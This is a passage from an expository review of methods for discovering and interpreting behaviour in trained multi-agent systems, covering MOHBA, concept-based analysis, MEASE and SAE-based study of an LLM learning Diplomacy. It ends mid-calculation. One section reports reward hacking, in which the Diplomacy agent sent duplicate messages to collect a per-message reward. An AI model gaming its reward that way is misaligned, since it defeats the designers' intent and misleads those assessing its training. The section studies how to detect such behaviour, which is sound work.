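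Rishav and colleagues tested the method on a simulated running robot, the submarine game Seaquest, and a small grid with lava and two goals. They found clusters with clear meanings, such as crossing the lava and refilling the submarine's oxygen. But five of the 12 clusters for the grid have names that include "exploration", and two more are both called "transition stage". The researchers attribute the exploration clusters to the agents, which were only partly trained and still explored a lot. The algorithm may also have split one behaviour into several clusters. The researchers chose the value of $\lambda$ to make the clusters easy for people to interpret, so finding many interpretable clusters is not independent evidence that the method works.

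To attribute an agent's action to a behaviour, researchers train a separate network to imitate the segments in each cluster, then find the network whose action probabilities are closest to the agent's. Suppose the agent's probabilities of going left, straight on and right are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The network that imitates "approach the goal" has probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the one that imitates "follow the wall" has 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The cross-entropy, which is lower for a closer match, is 0.83 for the first network and 1.89 for the second, so they attribute the action to approaching the goal.

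This shows which behaviour an action resembles but doesn't explain why the agent chose it. An agent may turn left to reach a goal or to avoid lava, and the imitators of those two behaviours could have nearly the same probabilities. The method also selects the closest imitator even when none is a good match, so an analyst should set a maximum distance and leave any action beyond it unexplained.

All three tests involved a single agent. With several agents, the state includes the others' positions, so an agent's code could change because its teammate moved, even if the agent did nothing new.

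### One agent at a time or all together

Jaderberg and colleagues clustered each player's segments separately, although the features included the other players' positions. This was enough to find teammate following, but, as with the two rescue robots, separate fingerprints can fail to show how a team divides its work. Suppose two teammates each spend 30% of their time defending the base. Their fingerprints would be the same whether they decided independently, in which case both would be defending at once 9% of the time, or took turns and never defended at the same time.

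An analyst can detect the difference by counting how often each pair of clusters occurs at the same moment. With 32 clusters, two players have 1,024 possible combinations, which is manageable with hundreds of thousands of segments. Four players have more than a million, and most of them would never appear in the recordings.

An analyst could instead add features that describe relations between agents, such as the distance between them and how fast they are approaching each other. Whether this helps depends on the behaviour. In Chen's tests on predicting social behaviours in pairs of mice, using only measurements of relations between the mice scored 79.9, compared with 64.2 for measurements of each mouse alone. For predicting the strain of three mice and the lighting they were in, relations scored 68.6 and individual measurements 83.9. Finding both teamwork and individual habits therefore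 requires both kinds of information, which is why Omidshafiei and colleagues designed MOHBA to learn separate latent vectors for the team and for each agent.

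## Clustering joint and individual behaviour together

MOHBA works on raw recordings of states and actions, so it doesn't need a hand-written list of features like the one Jaderberg and colleagues used for capture the flag. Omidshafiei and colleagues designed it for an analyst who has these recordings but no record of the rewards, can't inspect the agents' networks or rerun the environment, and doesn't know which training run or checkpoint produced each trajectory. People who study another team's agents are often in this position. Because the method doesn't use rewards, it also applies to curiosity-driven agents and to people playing a game.

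### A joint vector and a local vector for each agent

MOHBA models each episode as if it began with a joint latent vector, $z_\omega$, which describes what the agents will do together, such as "everyone goes to the top-left hill". The joint vector influences a local latent vector for each agent, $z^i_\alpha$, which describes what agent $i$ will do. The agent picks all its actions based on the situation $s$ and its local vector, using a policy $\pi^i(a^i \mid s, z^i_\alpha)$. These policies are networks trained to imitate the recorded agents, which may contain nothing like these vectors themselves.

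The joint vector is meant to capture how the agents' choices depend on each other. In the rescue-robot example, each of the two robots went to the fire first in 55% of episodes. A model that treated their choices as independent would predict that both go to the fire in 30% of episodes and both to the victim in 20%, but the true figures are 10% and 0%. With a joint vector, the model can represent the three combinations that occur and leave out the fourth.

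Training should make the recorded trajectories as probable as possible. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the probabilities of its starting state, of each change from one state to the next, and of each action. The first two depend only on the environment, so they stay the same whatever the networks learn and drop out of the objective. That is why MOHBA needs no simulator. The remaining calculation would require adding up over every possible set of latent vectors, so the researchers maximise a lower bound instead:

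$$J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t,i} \log \pi^i(a^i_t \mid s_t, z^i_\alpha)\Big] - \beta\Big(\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z^i_\alpha \mid \tau)\,\|\,p(z^i_\alpha \mid z_\omega)\big)\Big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_\omega \mid \tau)\,\|\,p(z_\omega)\big)\Big]\Big)$$

Each $q$ is an encoder that takes a trajectory as input and outputs a probability distribution over vectors, and each $p$ is a reference distribution, or prior.

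- The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. It rises when the reconstructed policies give a high probability to the actions that the agents took.
- The local KL term compares each agent's local vector with a prediction based on the joint vector. It is small when the joint vector contains enough information to predict what each agent did.
- The joint KL term limits how much information the joint vector can hold, in the same way as the penalty in an ordinary variational autoencoder.

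The reconstructed policies receive only the local vectors, so the recorded actions do not directly train the joint vector. Instead, training makes it summarise the local vectors with as small a KL penalty as possible. The weight $\beta$ applies to both KL terms, so changing it does not directly alter the balance between them. It mainly affects how much detail the local vectors keep.

The joint and local encoders are both long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, a type of recurrent network, and read each trajectory forwards and backwards. The joint prior is a mixture of eight Gaussians, chosen because it encourages distinct clusters. The local prior is a small network that turns a joint vector into one Gaussian for each agent. All the agents share the same local encoder, local prior and reconstructed policy, which also receive a label identifying the agent.

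A model like this can fail by giving every trajectory the same vector, which brings the KL terms to zero but makes the vectors useless for analysis. To prevent this, the researchers repeatedly raised $\beta$ from zero to its full value during training, giving the encoders periods when they could learn to store information with little KL penalty.

### What the model assumes about the agents

In the formula, the joint vector can affect an agent's actions only through that agent's local vector. Omidshafiei and colleagues justify this in the *Appendix for 'Beyond Rewards'* by noting that researchers often train agents with shared information but have them act on their own observations. An agent that can't observe the team's overall plan can't respond to it directly.

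The assumption is less natural when one controller picks all the agents' actions. Suppose the controller flips a coin at every step and sends both robots left or both right. Given the local vectors, the model treats the two robots' actions as independent at each step, so it would predict that they go in different directions half the time. The model could avoid this error only if the vectors stored the whole sequence of coin flips.

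A second restriction in the published code is that each local encoder reads only one agent's states and actions, and that agent's reconstructed policy also uses only its own state. In hide-and-seek, the researchers included the other agents' positions in each agent's state, so a local vector could represent "follows its teammate". In the hill-climbing task, an agent's state is just its own position, so a local vector can represent the path a follower took but not that it was following another agent.

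### Three joint behaviours instead of four

The clearest demonstration uses a game with two agents and two circular regions, A and B. Both agents earn 1 point per step if at least one is in A and neither is outside the circles. Otherwise, they earn nothing. Omidshafiei and colleagues trained 50 pairs of agents and saved 20,000 trajectories from all stages of training.

The local vectors formed two main clusters for each agent, one for going to A and one for going to B. Combining these would give four joint behaviours, but the joint vectors formed only three main clusters, for (A, A), (A, B) and (B, A). These are the three combinations that earn points. MOHBA had no access to the points, and found three clusters because trained agents rarely settled in B together.

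The KL terms show why a fourth cluster would not help. Suppose each local vector is a single number, near −3 for A and near 3 for B, with a standard deviation of 1, and the three joint behaviours are equally common. Without the joint vector, each agent's local prior would have to cover both values with one wide distribution, giving an average KL term of 1.10 per agent, or 2.20 for the two. If the joint vector identifies the combination, the local KL terms fall to about zero. Using three well-separated joint clusters adds a joint KL term of $\ln 3$, or 1.10, so the total is halved. A fourth equally weighted cluster for (B, B) would raise the joint term to $\ln 4$, or 1.39, without making any trajectory easier to predict.

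The researchers then followed single training runs through the latent space. In one run, the agents soon settled on one joint behaviour. In another, they switched back and forth between two joint clusters. The local vectors showed that agent 0 kept going to the same region while agent 1 kept changing where it went.

The payoffs suggest why agent 1 switched. Of the three combinations, only (A, A) and (A, B) differ in agent 1's choice alone, so agent 0 must have stayed in A. With agent 0 there, agent 1 earns the same in A and in B, so the reward gives it no reason to prefer either. The return would have barely changed during these switches, so an analyst who watched only the learning curve would probably have missed them. She could also have found them by recording which circle each agent ended up in, but only if she already knew that the circles mattered.

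### Comparison with simpler models

Omidshafiei and colleagues compared MOHBA with two simpler models. One is an LSTM that predicts each agent's next action and whose final internal state summarises the trajectory. The other is a flat autoencoder, which has a joint vector but no local ones. They measured each model's action-prediction loss, which is the error in reproducing the agents' actions. They also ran K-means on each model's summaries of the joint behaviour and measured within-cluster distance, the average distance of trajectories from the mean trajectory of their cluster. Lower values are better on both measures.

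| | LSTM | Flat autoencoder | MOHBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hill climbing** | | | |
| Action-prediction loss | 4.8 | 6.9 | 1.3 |
| Within-cluster distance, 4 clusters | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Within-cluster distance, 8 clusters | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Within-cluster distance, 16 clusters | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| **Coordination game** | | | |
| Action-prediction loss | 2.9 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| Within-cluster distance, 4 clusters | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
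| Within-cluster distance, 8 clusters | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Within-cluster distance, 16 clusters | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

MOHBA predicts actions much better than the flat autoencoder in hill climbing and somewhat better in the coordination game, but it groups joint behaviour no better. In hill climbing, their grouping scores differ by 0.01 or 0.02, with each method sometimes ahead, and the reported spread is more than 0.1. The flat autoencoder's plots also show the three joint behaviours of the coordination game, while the LSTM's do not.

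The gap in action-prediction loss is hard to interpret because the models had different amounts of information. The flat autoencoder describes all three hill climbers with one vector of 4 or 8 numbers, while MOHBA's reconstructed policies use a vector of that size for each agent, which gives 12 or 24 numbers in total. Omidshafiei and colleagues found that longer vectors improve reconstruction, and that length matters more than $\beta$, so a flat autoencoder with 24 numbers would have been a fairer comparison. The LSTM was also at a disadvantage because it had to predict actions in advance, while MOHBA's encoders received the whole trajectory, including the actions to be reproduced.

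Action-prediction loss also measures only the local part of MOHBA, because the reconstructed policies never receive the joint vector. Within-cluster distance measures only the joint part. Neither metric measures the link between the two, which is the reason for using a hierarchy. The best evidence for the link is the run in which agent 1 kept switching. The flat autoencoder couldn't have shown this because it has no local vectors. A model with separate local vectors and no joint vector might have shown it just as well, but the researchers didn't include one in the comparison.

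The distances in the table hint at the number of behaviours. In the coordination game, increasing the number of clusters from 4 to 16 hardly reduces the distance, as expected if there are only three main behaviours. In hill climbing, the same increase reduces the distance from 0.46 to 0.17, which fits a task with 27 possible combinations of hills and suggests that 16 clusters may still be too few.

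### Finding the concepts behind a number

A latent space is easier to use if the analyst can ask where in it the agents spread out or earn a lot. To do this, Omidshafiei and colleagues adapted ConceptSHAP, an existing method for explaining neural networks. They applied it to hill climbing as follows:

1. Calculate a characteristic for every trajectory and sort the trajectories into five classes by its value. The first characteristic was dispersion, the sum of the agents' distances from their common centre at the last step.
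2. Run K-means on the joint vectors and treat each cluster centre as a candidate concept.
3. Score each trajectory's joint vector by its similarity to each concept.
4. Train a small network to predict the class from these scores alone.
5. Measure how much each concept contributes to the accuracy for each class, then plot the 20 trajectories closest to the top concept.

The contribution in step 5 is a Shapley value, a measure from game theory for dividing credit among members of a team. For concept $c_j$ and class $k$, it is

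$$\lambda_j = \sum_{S \subseteq C \setminus c_j} \frac{(m-|S|-1)!\,|S|!}{m!}\big[\eta_k(S \cup \{c_j\}) - \eta_k(S)\big]$$

where $C$ is the set of all $m$ concepts and $\eta_k(S)$ is the accuracy for class $k$ using only the concepts in $S$. Suppose there are two concepts. The accuracy is 20% with neither, 50% with the first, 30% with the second and 70% with both. The first concept adds 30 points on its own and 40 when the second is already there, so its value is 35. The second adds 10 or 20, so its value is 15. Together they account for the full gain of 50 points. With 16 concepts, there are 65,536 subsets to consider, so the researchers used an approximation.

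The network predicted the right dispersion class for 54% of held-out trajectories, against 20% for guessing. The top concepts made sense. In the lowest class, the agents barely left the centre. In the second class they all went to one hill, in the third they went to two, and in the highest two classes they covered all three. When the researchers repeated the test with the team's return instead of dispersion, the accuracy was 61%, although the concepts for two of the middle classes overlapped.

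These accuracies look modest, which may be partly due to the classes. If the agents cover all three hills in both of the top two classes, the network has to separate episodes that a viewer would describe in the same way. A more important limitation is that the method relies on experts to define dispersion. It can show which joint behaviours go with high or low dispersion, but it can't identify dispersion as a statistic worth measuring.

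### Four legs and one walker

The other environments have bodies that are harder to describe than points on a plane.

| Environment | Agents | Steps per episode | Source of the recordings | Trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill climbing | 3 | 50 | 50 training runs | 25,000 |
| Coordination game | 2 | 50 | 50 training runs | 20,000 |
| HalfCheetah | 2 | 200 | 30 training runs | 100,000 |
| AntWalker | 4 | 300 | Runs with 50 seeds and varied settings | Not given |
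| Hide-and-seek | 4 | 200 | 4 published checkpoints | 400 |

In HalfCheetah, one agent controls the back leg of a simulated running animal and the other controls the front leg. Omidshafiei and colleagues picked three example trajectories, each from a different joint cluster. In the first, the cheetah moves forward by vibrating its limbs slightly. In the second, it bounces along with its torso arched up, and in the third it stays close to the ground with its torso arched down.

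For the second and third examples, the back leg's local vectors were close together and the front leg's were far apart. The researchers checked this by overlaying frames from the recordings with the torso in the same position. The back leg moved similarly in both, but the front leg stayed much closer to the head in the third example. The result is useful because the tilt of the torso makes the whole body look different, so a viewer could easily think that both legs had changed. However, the researchers selected this one pair of examples, so it doesn't show how often the local vectors identify the right leg.

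About 93% of the HalfCheetah recordings also show poor running, earning less than half of the highest return in the collection. Clusters of bad running could therefore take up most of the map, so an analyst who wants to understand the best runners would need to look closely at the remaining 7% or train a separate model on them.

In AntWalker, four agents each control one leg of a simulated ant. One joint cluster had a medium return, and when the researchers looked closer, they found that one agent had learned a reasonably good walking movement while the other three stood still. The team's return would not reveal this, since four mediocre walkers might earn the same, and a plot of the body's path would not reveal it either. The algorithm saved the researchers much of the searching, but they still had to watch the agents to work out what behaviour the cluster contained.

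In all four environments where the researchers trained the agents themselves, trajectories with similar returns tended to lie near each other in the latent space, even though MOHBA had no information about rewards. This is reassuring but not very surprising, because an ant that falls over moves differently from one that walks, and a model that reproduces movements will usually separate the two.

### Matching the labels in hide-and-seek

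Omidshafiei and colleagues also tested MOHBA on agents they had not trained, using hide-and-seek policies that OpenAI had published from several labelled stages of training. They took the first four stages (running and chasing, fort building, ramp use and ramp defence) and recorded 100 episodes of each with two hiders, two seekers, three boxes and a ramp. They trained MOHBA on all 400 recordings together without the labels, then coloured each point in the latent space by its label.

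The colours formed visible groups for both the joint vectors and the individual agents. The seekers' behaviour during running and chasing was especially distinct. Fort building was slightly closer to ramp defence than ramp use was, although ramp use comes between them in training. The researchers suggest that seekers struggle to find the hiders during both fort building and ramp defence, because the hiders have either blocked the entrances or put the ramp out of reach.

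This is the most realistic test in the study, but its result is the least precise. The evidence is a picture, without numbers for how many points fall in a group with others of the same label or how the match compares with a simpler method's, although an agreement score would have been easy to calculate.

The labels also apply to whole checkpoints rather than individual episodes. Agents that have learned to put away the ramp still build forts, and in some of their 100 episodes they may not touch the ramp. Four policies from different points in training will also differ in many small ways, such as how fast the agents move or how often they bump into walls. MOHBA could separate the four colours by these differences, without representing forts or ramps. To test for this, an analyst could count the locked boxes and moved ramps in each recording and see whether these counts predict the recording's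 position in the latent space better than the checkpoint does.

The test also leaves out the last two stages, box surfing and surf defence. The people who trained the agents had not expected box surfing, so including it would have been a good test of whether the method can alert an analyst to unexpected behaviour. The test also doesn't show how well the method finds rare behaviours. Each of the four labels accounts for a quarter of the data, which makes them much easier to find than a strategy that appears in four episodes out of 400.

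### One vector per episode, and other limits

MOHBA gives each agent one local vector for the whole episode. That suits a task in which an agent walks to a hill and stays there. But in hide-and-seek, a hider may build a fort, notice a gap and run, and a single vector has to describe all of it. Two agents that swap roles halfway through could look alike, as they can with System Neural Diversity. An analyst could cut the episodes into segments before training, as Jaderberg and colleagues did, but would then have to choose the segment length.

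Omidshafiei and colleagues see storage as a limitation. With the inputs they used for hide-and-seek, an episode takes up about a third of a megabyte if each number takes four bytes. Storing all 380 million episodes up to the discovery of box surfing would require nearly 130 terabytes, though a sample of one in every thousand episodes would fit on a laptop. They propose either a version of their method that learns as the recordings arrive, so that an analyst can delete old ones, or a system that saves only episodes unlike the known clusters.

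The second idea would help with rare strategies, but the saved episodes would no longer show how common each behaviour is, so the analyst would also need a random sample. An encoder that has never processed box surfing may place it in the middle of a familiar cluster, so it would be safer to also save episodes whose actions the model reconstructs badly.

The settings also affect what an analyst finds. In HalfCheetah, vectors of eight numbers tended to produce more joint clusters than vectors of four, much as a lower merging threshold produces more behavioural patterns in *Learning from the Test*. The researchers compared plots by eye for two vector lengths and two values of $\beta$ in three environments. The main clusters remained in all three, and the researchers conclude that the method is not very sensitive to its settings. The plots are good evidence that the big clusters are robust,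 but they provide little evidence about the small ones.

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of MOHBA. The closest is an attempt to reproduce a related method for single agents, which explains an agent's decisions by clustering the trajectories it learned from. In *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'* (2024), the replicators obtained more data points than the original study for the submarine game Seaquest, and had trouble matching some of the meanings the original researchers gave to clusters. In another environment, one behaviour had its own cluster with 60 trajectories but not with 250. The replicators suspect that each cluster had to hold more trajectories and so became less specific. MOHBA uses a mixture of eight clouds however many recordings it receives, so an analyst should check whether the same clusters appear with twice the data.

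### Subgroups within a team

A single joint vector may be too coarse to describe a large team. In a battle with ten soldiers, three might circle behind the enemy while the others hold a line, and a moment later they might regroup. In *Variational Offline Multi-agent Skill Discovery*, Chen, Lan and Aggarwal (2025) look for patterns of coordination within such subgroups. Ten agents can be divided into subgroups in 115,975 ways, so checking them all at every moment is impractical.

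Chen and colleagues' method cuts recordings into segments of five steps and compresses each agent's segment into a vector. A grouping network then assigns the agents to subgroups one after another, based on the state of the game and the assignments so far. For each subgroup, the method finds the closest entry in a learned list of joint patterns, and a decoder reconstructs the agents' actions from that entry. The grouping network makes all-or-nothing choices, which rule out the usual gradient method, so it is trained by reinforcement learning with accurate reconstruction as the goal. In principle, the network groups agents together only if that makes their actions easier to reconstruct.

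They call the patterns skills and aim to use them to help new agents learn faster. They extracted the skills from recordings of well-trained agents in small StarCraft battles, then trained new agents that chose among these skills instead of single actions. The new agents did far better than agents trained with two standard algorithms, which never won, in three larger battles where the only reward was for eliminating every enemy.

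Win rates are indirect evidence for someone who wants to understand agents, because a skill can be useful to a new agent even if no person can tell what it is. Five steps may also be too short to contain anything a person would call a strategy. One comparison casts some doubt on the subgroup patterns. Chen and colleagues split the joint patterns from one version of their method into individual skills and let each agent choose its own. These agents consistently did better than agents that had to use each joint pattern as a unit. A second version, which stores individual and group patterns in separate lists, did best in the hardest battles, so group patterns may be more useful when the task is difficult.

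*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) also puts clusters of recorded play to practical use. The researchers train an autoencoder on games between pairs of agents, group the latent vectors, and treat each group as a type of partner for a new agent to practise with. Their decoder predicts several future actions instead of one, which is worth copying for behavioural analysis because an agent's next action often just continues the last one, while its next several actions depend more on where it is going.

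### Turning clusters into instructions

*MEASE* (Wai, Geng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to MOHBA's original purpose. It summarises a trained team's play as a short list of joint actions, then tests the summary by having agents follow it. A neural network first groups similar joint actions from 1,000 recorded episodes, then groups similar sequences of those actions. The network stores patterns explicitly, so a person can read them. For a task in which three agents balance a ball on a platform, it reduced the 1,000 episodes to 59 sequences.

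An algorithm then divides a stored sequence into intervals, keeps only the actions that at least two agents take in each interval, and merges repeats. For four tanks in a StarCraft battle, the resulting script is to move away from the enemy, spread out, pull back again, advance, and then fire at enemies 1, 4, 2 and 3 in that order.

Agents following this script won 93.2% of games, compared with 93.7% for the trained policies. Wai and colleagues then changed one of the spreading moves, which reduced the win rate to 88.1%. Removing the spreading altogether reduced it to 19.8%. Running the script is a much tougher test than checking whether a cluster looks sensible, because the agents would have lost if the summary had left out something essential.

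A fixed script can work here because the battle hardly varies from one game to the next. The researchers report no such win rates for the balancing task, in which the objects start in random places. Although the script wins, the trained tanks may not have been following one. They may have been reacting to the enemy, and reacting the same way each game because the enemy's moves were the same. An analyst could test this by changing an enemy's starting position and checking whether the tanks still follow the script.

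The rule that at least two agents must take an action also removes behaviour unique to one agent, which MOHBA's local vectors can reveal. Applied to the AntWalker team with a single working leg, the rule would keep the three agents that stood still and delete the one that walked. The method also requires similar agents, a fixed list of possible actions and a record of who won, none of which MOHBA needs. In a study, 31 people gave the method's explanations median ratings between 3.8 and 4.0 out of 5 for clarity, usefulness and satisfaction. These ratings show that people liked the explanations, but the study did not test their understanding with questions about the agents.

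Two of MOHBA's creators also worked on a way to find idle agents like the three in AntWalker. In *Concept-based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2022) train policies that must first estimate a set of human-understandable concepts and then choose actions based on those estimates. An analyst can overwrite an estimate during play and see how the agent responds. If changing an agent's estimates about its teammates doesn't affect its behaviour, it probably isn't coordinating with them. The researchers found evidence that this exposes idle agents, and their policies performed as well as ordinary ones. But researchers must choose the concepts and build them into the network before training, so the method can't help an analyst who has only recordings of existing agents.

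## Using language models to describe changes in behaviour

When the agents are language models, most of each recording is text. Each agent reads a description of the game, writes out its reasoning, and acts by writing messages and commands. An analyst can't plot this text as a path between hills, and she has to turn it into numbers before a clustering algorithm can use it. But she can have other language models read it and name the behaviours, which Omidshafiei and colleagues did themselves by looking at plots.

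There is usually far too much text for a person to read. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied a language model as it learned Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players control the European powers of the early twentieth century. Players negotiate in private and then reveal their orders at the same time, and they don't have to keep their promises. The model played France and could send messages, give orders and write a private diary.

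Two training runs produced 6,400 trajectories. The main analysis covers 900 of them, 36 from each of 25 batches in the more successful run. Each trajectory has around 50,000 tokens (a token is a short word or part of a longer one), so a person would need roughly 2,250 hours to read all 900.

### Features from a separate model

Yan and colleagues built two pipelines that turn these transcripts into hypotheses about how the agent changed. One of them uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the kind of network that *Playing Dumb* applied to chess. If $x$ is the list of activations for one token, the SAE calculates

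$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where $z$ is a much longer list of features, $f$ sets most of them to zero, and $\hat{x}$ is an attempt to rebuild $x$. Training makes $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible while keeping few features active.

Suppose $x$ has only two numbers and the SAE has three features. Their directions are (1, 0) for threats, (0, 1) for royal titles and (0.6, 0.8) for a monarch's ultimatum. Then $x$ = (3, 4) could be described as 3 units of threat plus 4 of royal titles, or as 5 units of ultimatum. The SAE favours the second description because it uses only one feature. When an SAE has enough features, many of them respond to something a person can name.

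The SAE came from Gemma 3, a Google language model that took no part in the games. It turns 5,376 activations into about 262,000 features. The pipeline has four steps:

1. Run the transcripts through Gemma and record which features are active on the tokens that the agent wrote, ignoring the game's replies.
2. Combine each feature's activations over a trajectory, for example by adding them up, and calculate how strongly the result correlates with the batch number.
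3. Show a language model passages where a feature is highly active. Have it explain the feature and rate it from 1 to 5 on qualities such as how much it reveals about the agent's behaviour.
4. Drop features that score below 3 for interest, and have a language model group the rest into themes. Each theme, which the researchers call a Meta-Feature, comes with a description and a direction, such as "increases with training".

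Most of the correlations in step 2 are Spearman correlations, which compare rankings. A feature with totals of 2, 3 and 4 in three successive batches scores a perfect 1, as does one with totals of 2, 3 and 50. The score therefore shows how consistently a feature rises, not by how much. Totals also depend on length, so nearly every total would rise if the agent wrote twice as much per game late in training. About 60% of the features correlated positively with training, so an analyst who reuses the method should also try dividing the totals by the number of tokens.

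Yan and colleagues checked some features without using the SAE. For each feature in a group about Napoleon and empire, a language model listed 20 to 50 keywords, and a program counted them in the agent's messages and diary entries, adjusting for length. The counts rose along with the features, two of which ("empire" and "royal titles") jumped at batch 13. This is good evidence that the agent increasingly wrote like an emperor.

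Because Gemma never changes, any change in a feature must come from the agent's text. But Gemma can't detect anything that the agent represents internally but doesn't write down. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) instead applies an SAE to the trained model's own activations. The study trains one SAE on pooled activations from the original model and all its checkpoints, then freezes it so that each feature keeps the same direction throughout. If each checkpoint had its own SAE, feature 500 in one would have nothing to do with feature 500 in the next. Using the model's own activations requires access to its network, while an analyst can run Gemma on anyone's transcripts.

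### Summaries of summaries

The other pipeline uses language models throughout. One call condenses each game into a timeline and copies out the messages and diary entries word for word. A second call combines the 36 timelines from a batch into one report, with quotations to support its main observations. A final call uses the batch reports to propose 10 to 20 hypotheses about how behaviour changes during training.

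The summaries produced broad hypotheses, for example that the agent increasingly allied with others against Germany, took a more aggressive tone and made fewer errors with its commands. The SAE features picked up details of wording that the summaries largely missed, including imperial role-play, formal offers of alliance and ultimatums. They also revealed corrupted text and a growing use of languages other than English.

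Each stage of summarising can lose a behaviour. If the agent uses an odd phrase twice in a game, the timeline may still contain it, but a report on 36 games probably won't. Features don't have this problem, since a program adds them up over every token. But a strategy such as making peace with a neighbour and attacking two turns later may not correspond to any feature active on a single token.

### Hypotheses that experts like and hypotheses that help

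Three developers of the Diplomacy environment rated 54 hypotheses without knowing which pipeline each came from. They marked whether each one was helpful for understanding how the agent changed and whether it was clear. The summary hypotheses did best, with an average helpfulness of 0.90 out of 1.

Yan and colleagues then tested whether the hypotheses helped language models tell early play from late play. They showed models from three families pairs of 250-token excerpts, one from the first five batches and one from the last five, and asked which came later. Each model judged each pair once without a hypothesis and once with one. Only 3 of the 14 summary hypotheses significantly improved the models' accuracy, compared with 45% of single SAE features and 26 of 29 Meta-Features.

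The gap is striking, but the way the researchers chose the excerpts makes it harder to interpret. For a feature that increases, they took the late excerpt from a passage where the feature was active and chose the early one at random. Suppose threats appear in 10% of excerpts both early and late in training. The test would still pair a late excerpt that contains a threat with a random early one. A judge who has been told that threats increase would pick the excerpt with the threat and be right about 95% of the time, so the hypothesis would look useful even though it is false. A good result therefore shows that the description matches the feature, but the evidence for a change over training must come from the correlation in step 2.

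The researchers repeated the test with both excerpts chosen at random. The average gain from SAE features fell only from 8 points to 7, so selecting the excerpts doesn't explain most of the gain. However, the count of 26 out of 29 comes from the test with selected excerpts. Summary hypotheses gained 8.3 points on average with either way of choosing excerpts, slightly more than the features. This suggests the two pipelines may be closer than the counts imply.

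The two pipelines also used different instructions. The language model that wrote the Meta-Features had to make them specific enough for a monitor to tell two classes of text apart and include example phrases, while the one that wrote the summary hypotheses had to describe a behaviour concisely. Some of the Meta-Features' advantage may come from the request for specificity and examples, and a fairer comparison would give both pipelines the same instructions.

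The human results were much less favourable. Thirty-two volunteers judged pairs of excerpts with and without a hypothesis. Accuracy was above the baseline of 48% for 7 of 12 Meta-Features and 1 of 6 summary hypotheses. These are some of the results:

| Hypothesis | Pipeline | Accuracy with the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to territory ("my territory", "your domain") increase | SAE | 100% |
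| Focus on attacking Germany increases | Summaries | 89% |
| Imperial role-play increases | SAE | 83% |
| Offers of explicit exchanges increase | SAE | 46% |
| Errors with commands decrease | SAE | 25% |
| Diplomacy in foreign languages increases | SAE | 20% |
| Early elimination decreases | Summaries | 20% |
| Trouble submitting orders decreases | Summaries | 0% |

Each volunteer answered at most five questions with a hypothesis, so there were at most 160 answers, or about nine per hypothesis. Someone who guesses has a 9% chance of getting at least seven out of nine right, so one or two of 18 useless hypotheses would score that well by luck. Four scored 80% or more, so some of them probably help. But about half the hypotheses would score above the baseline even if all of them were useless, and 7 out of 12 is close to half.

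The study was designed to compare answers about the same pairs of excerpts with and without a hypothesis, but the published gains subtract the same 48% baseline from every score. Each hypothesis was tested on only five pairs, so it could look helpful or harmful just because its pairs were easy or misleading.

Yan and colleagues suggest that both kinds of hypothesis would be more useful with more and longer excerpts, and that short excerpts particularly disadvantage summary hypotheses, which describe patterns across a game. This is plausible for early elimination, since a reader can't tell from 190 words whether France will survive. The one summary hypothesis that helped was about attacking Germany, which can show up in a single message.

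But trouble submitting orders can also show up in a short excerpt, and the hypothesis about it scored 0%. All three hypotheses about something that decreases scored 25% or less. For these, the excerpt with the errors is the earlier one, and volunteers may simply have picked the excerpt that matched the description. The foreign-language hypothesis failed because several of its pairs contained no foreign language. Language models can read whole games, so the researchers could test their explanation by giving the judges complete transcripts.

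### A bad run and a pile of diary entries

Two cases show how the features might help someone running the training. In the first, one run kept improving while the other levelled off, but their rewards were similar until batch 9. Yan and colleagues trained a classifier on 20 SAE features at each batch to tell which run a trajectory came from. Its AUC passed 0.8 at batch 6 and was nearly perfect after batch 9.

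One feature accounted for most of this. It was active when the agent correctly used the command to end a phase of the game. In the good run its activation changed sharply from batch 6, while in the bad run it stayed roughly constant. Developers can see from this which command the agent has failed to learn, so it is more useful than a warning that something is wrong.

Comparing the two runs gives weaker evidence that features can predict failure. Any two training runs will differ in some way, and a classifier that separates these two has only learned to recognise them. The researchers also knew which run would fail when they looked for the difference. Someone watching a single run would have no good run to compare it with, and wouldn't know which of thousands of features should be changing. A fair test would choose the feature in advance and check whether it predicts the outcome of new runs.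 The developers wouldn't need an SAE to predict failure, since a program can count how often the agent ends a phase correctly.

The second case concerns reward hacking, or earning reward in a way the designers didn't intend. The agent received 0.02 points for every message it sent during movement phases, and one feature showed that it had, unsurprisingly, begun to send duplicate messages. When the researchers investigated by hand, they found that it was also writing duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. A second feature tracked the diary entries, and simple text matching confirmed that both kinds of duplicate became more common late in training.

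Yan and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking that spilled over into a similar action. That is a reasonable guess, since the same network writes both messages and diary entries, and a general tendency to repeat itself would affect both. But the agent's text was also becoming corrupted in other ways late in training, so the repetition might have grown without the message reward. Another training run without that reward would help to separate the two explanations. The discovery is useful under either explanation, because a designer worried about message spam would have counted messages and had no reason to count diary entries.

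### Putting the hypotheses into a prompt

If the hypotheses describe behaviour that wins games, they might improve the play of a language model that had not trained on Diplomacy. Yan and colleagues tested this with Qwen3. The model playing France received either the standard instructions alone or the same instructions plus ten behaviours, with three example passages for each. Adding the behaviours raised the average score by 14.2%, from 38.20 to 43.65, with reported spreads of 2.24 and 8.06. The paper gives $t = 2.91$ and $p = 0.006$.

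These figures don't fit the description of the experiment, which says that there were 20 games, ten in each condition. If the spreads are standard deviations and each condition had $n$ games, then

$$t = \frac{43.65 - 38.20}{\sqrt{(8.06^2 + 2.24^2)/n}}$$

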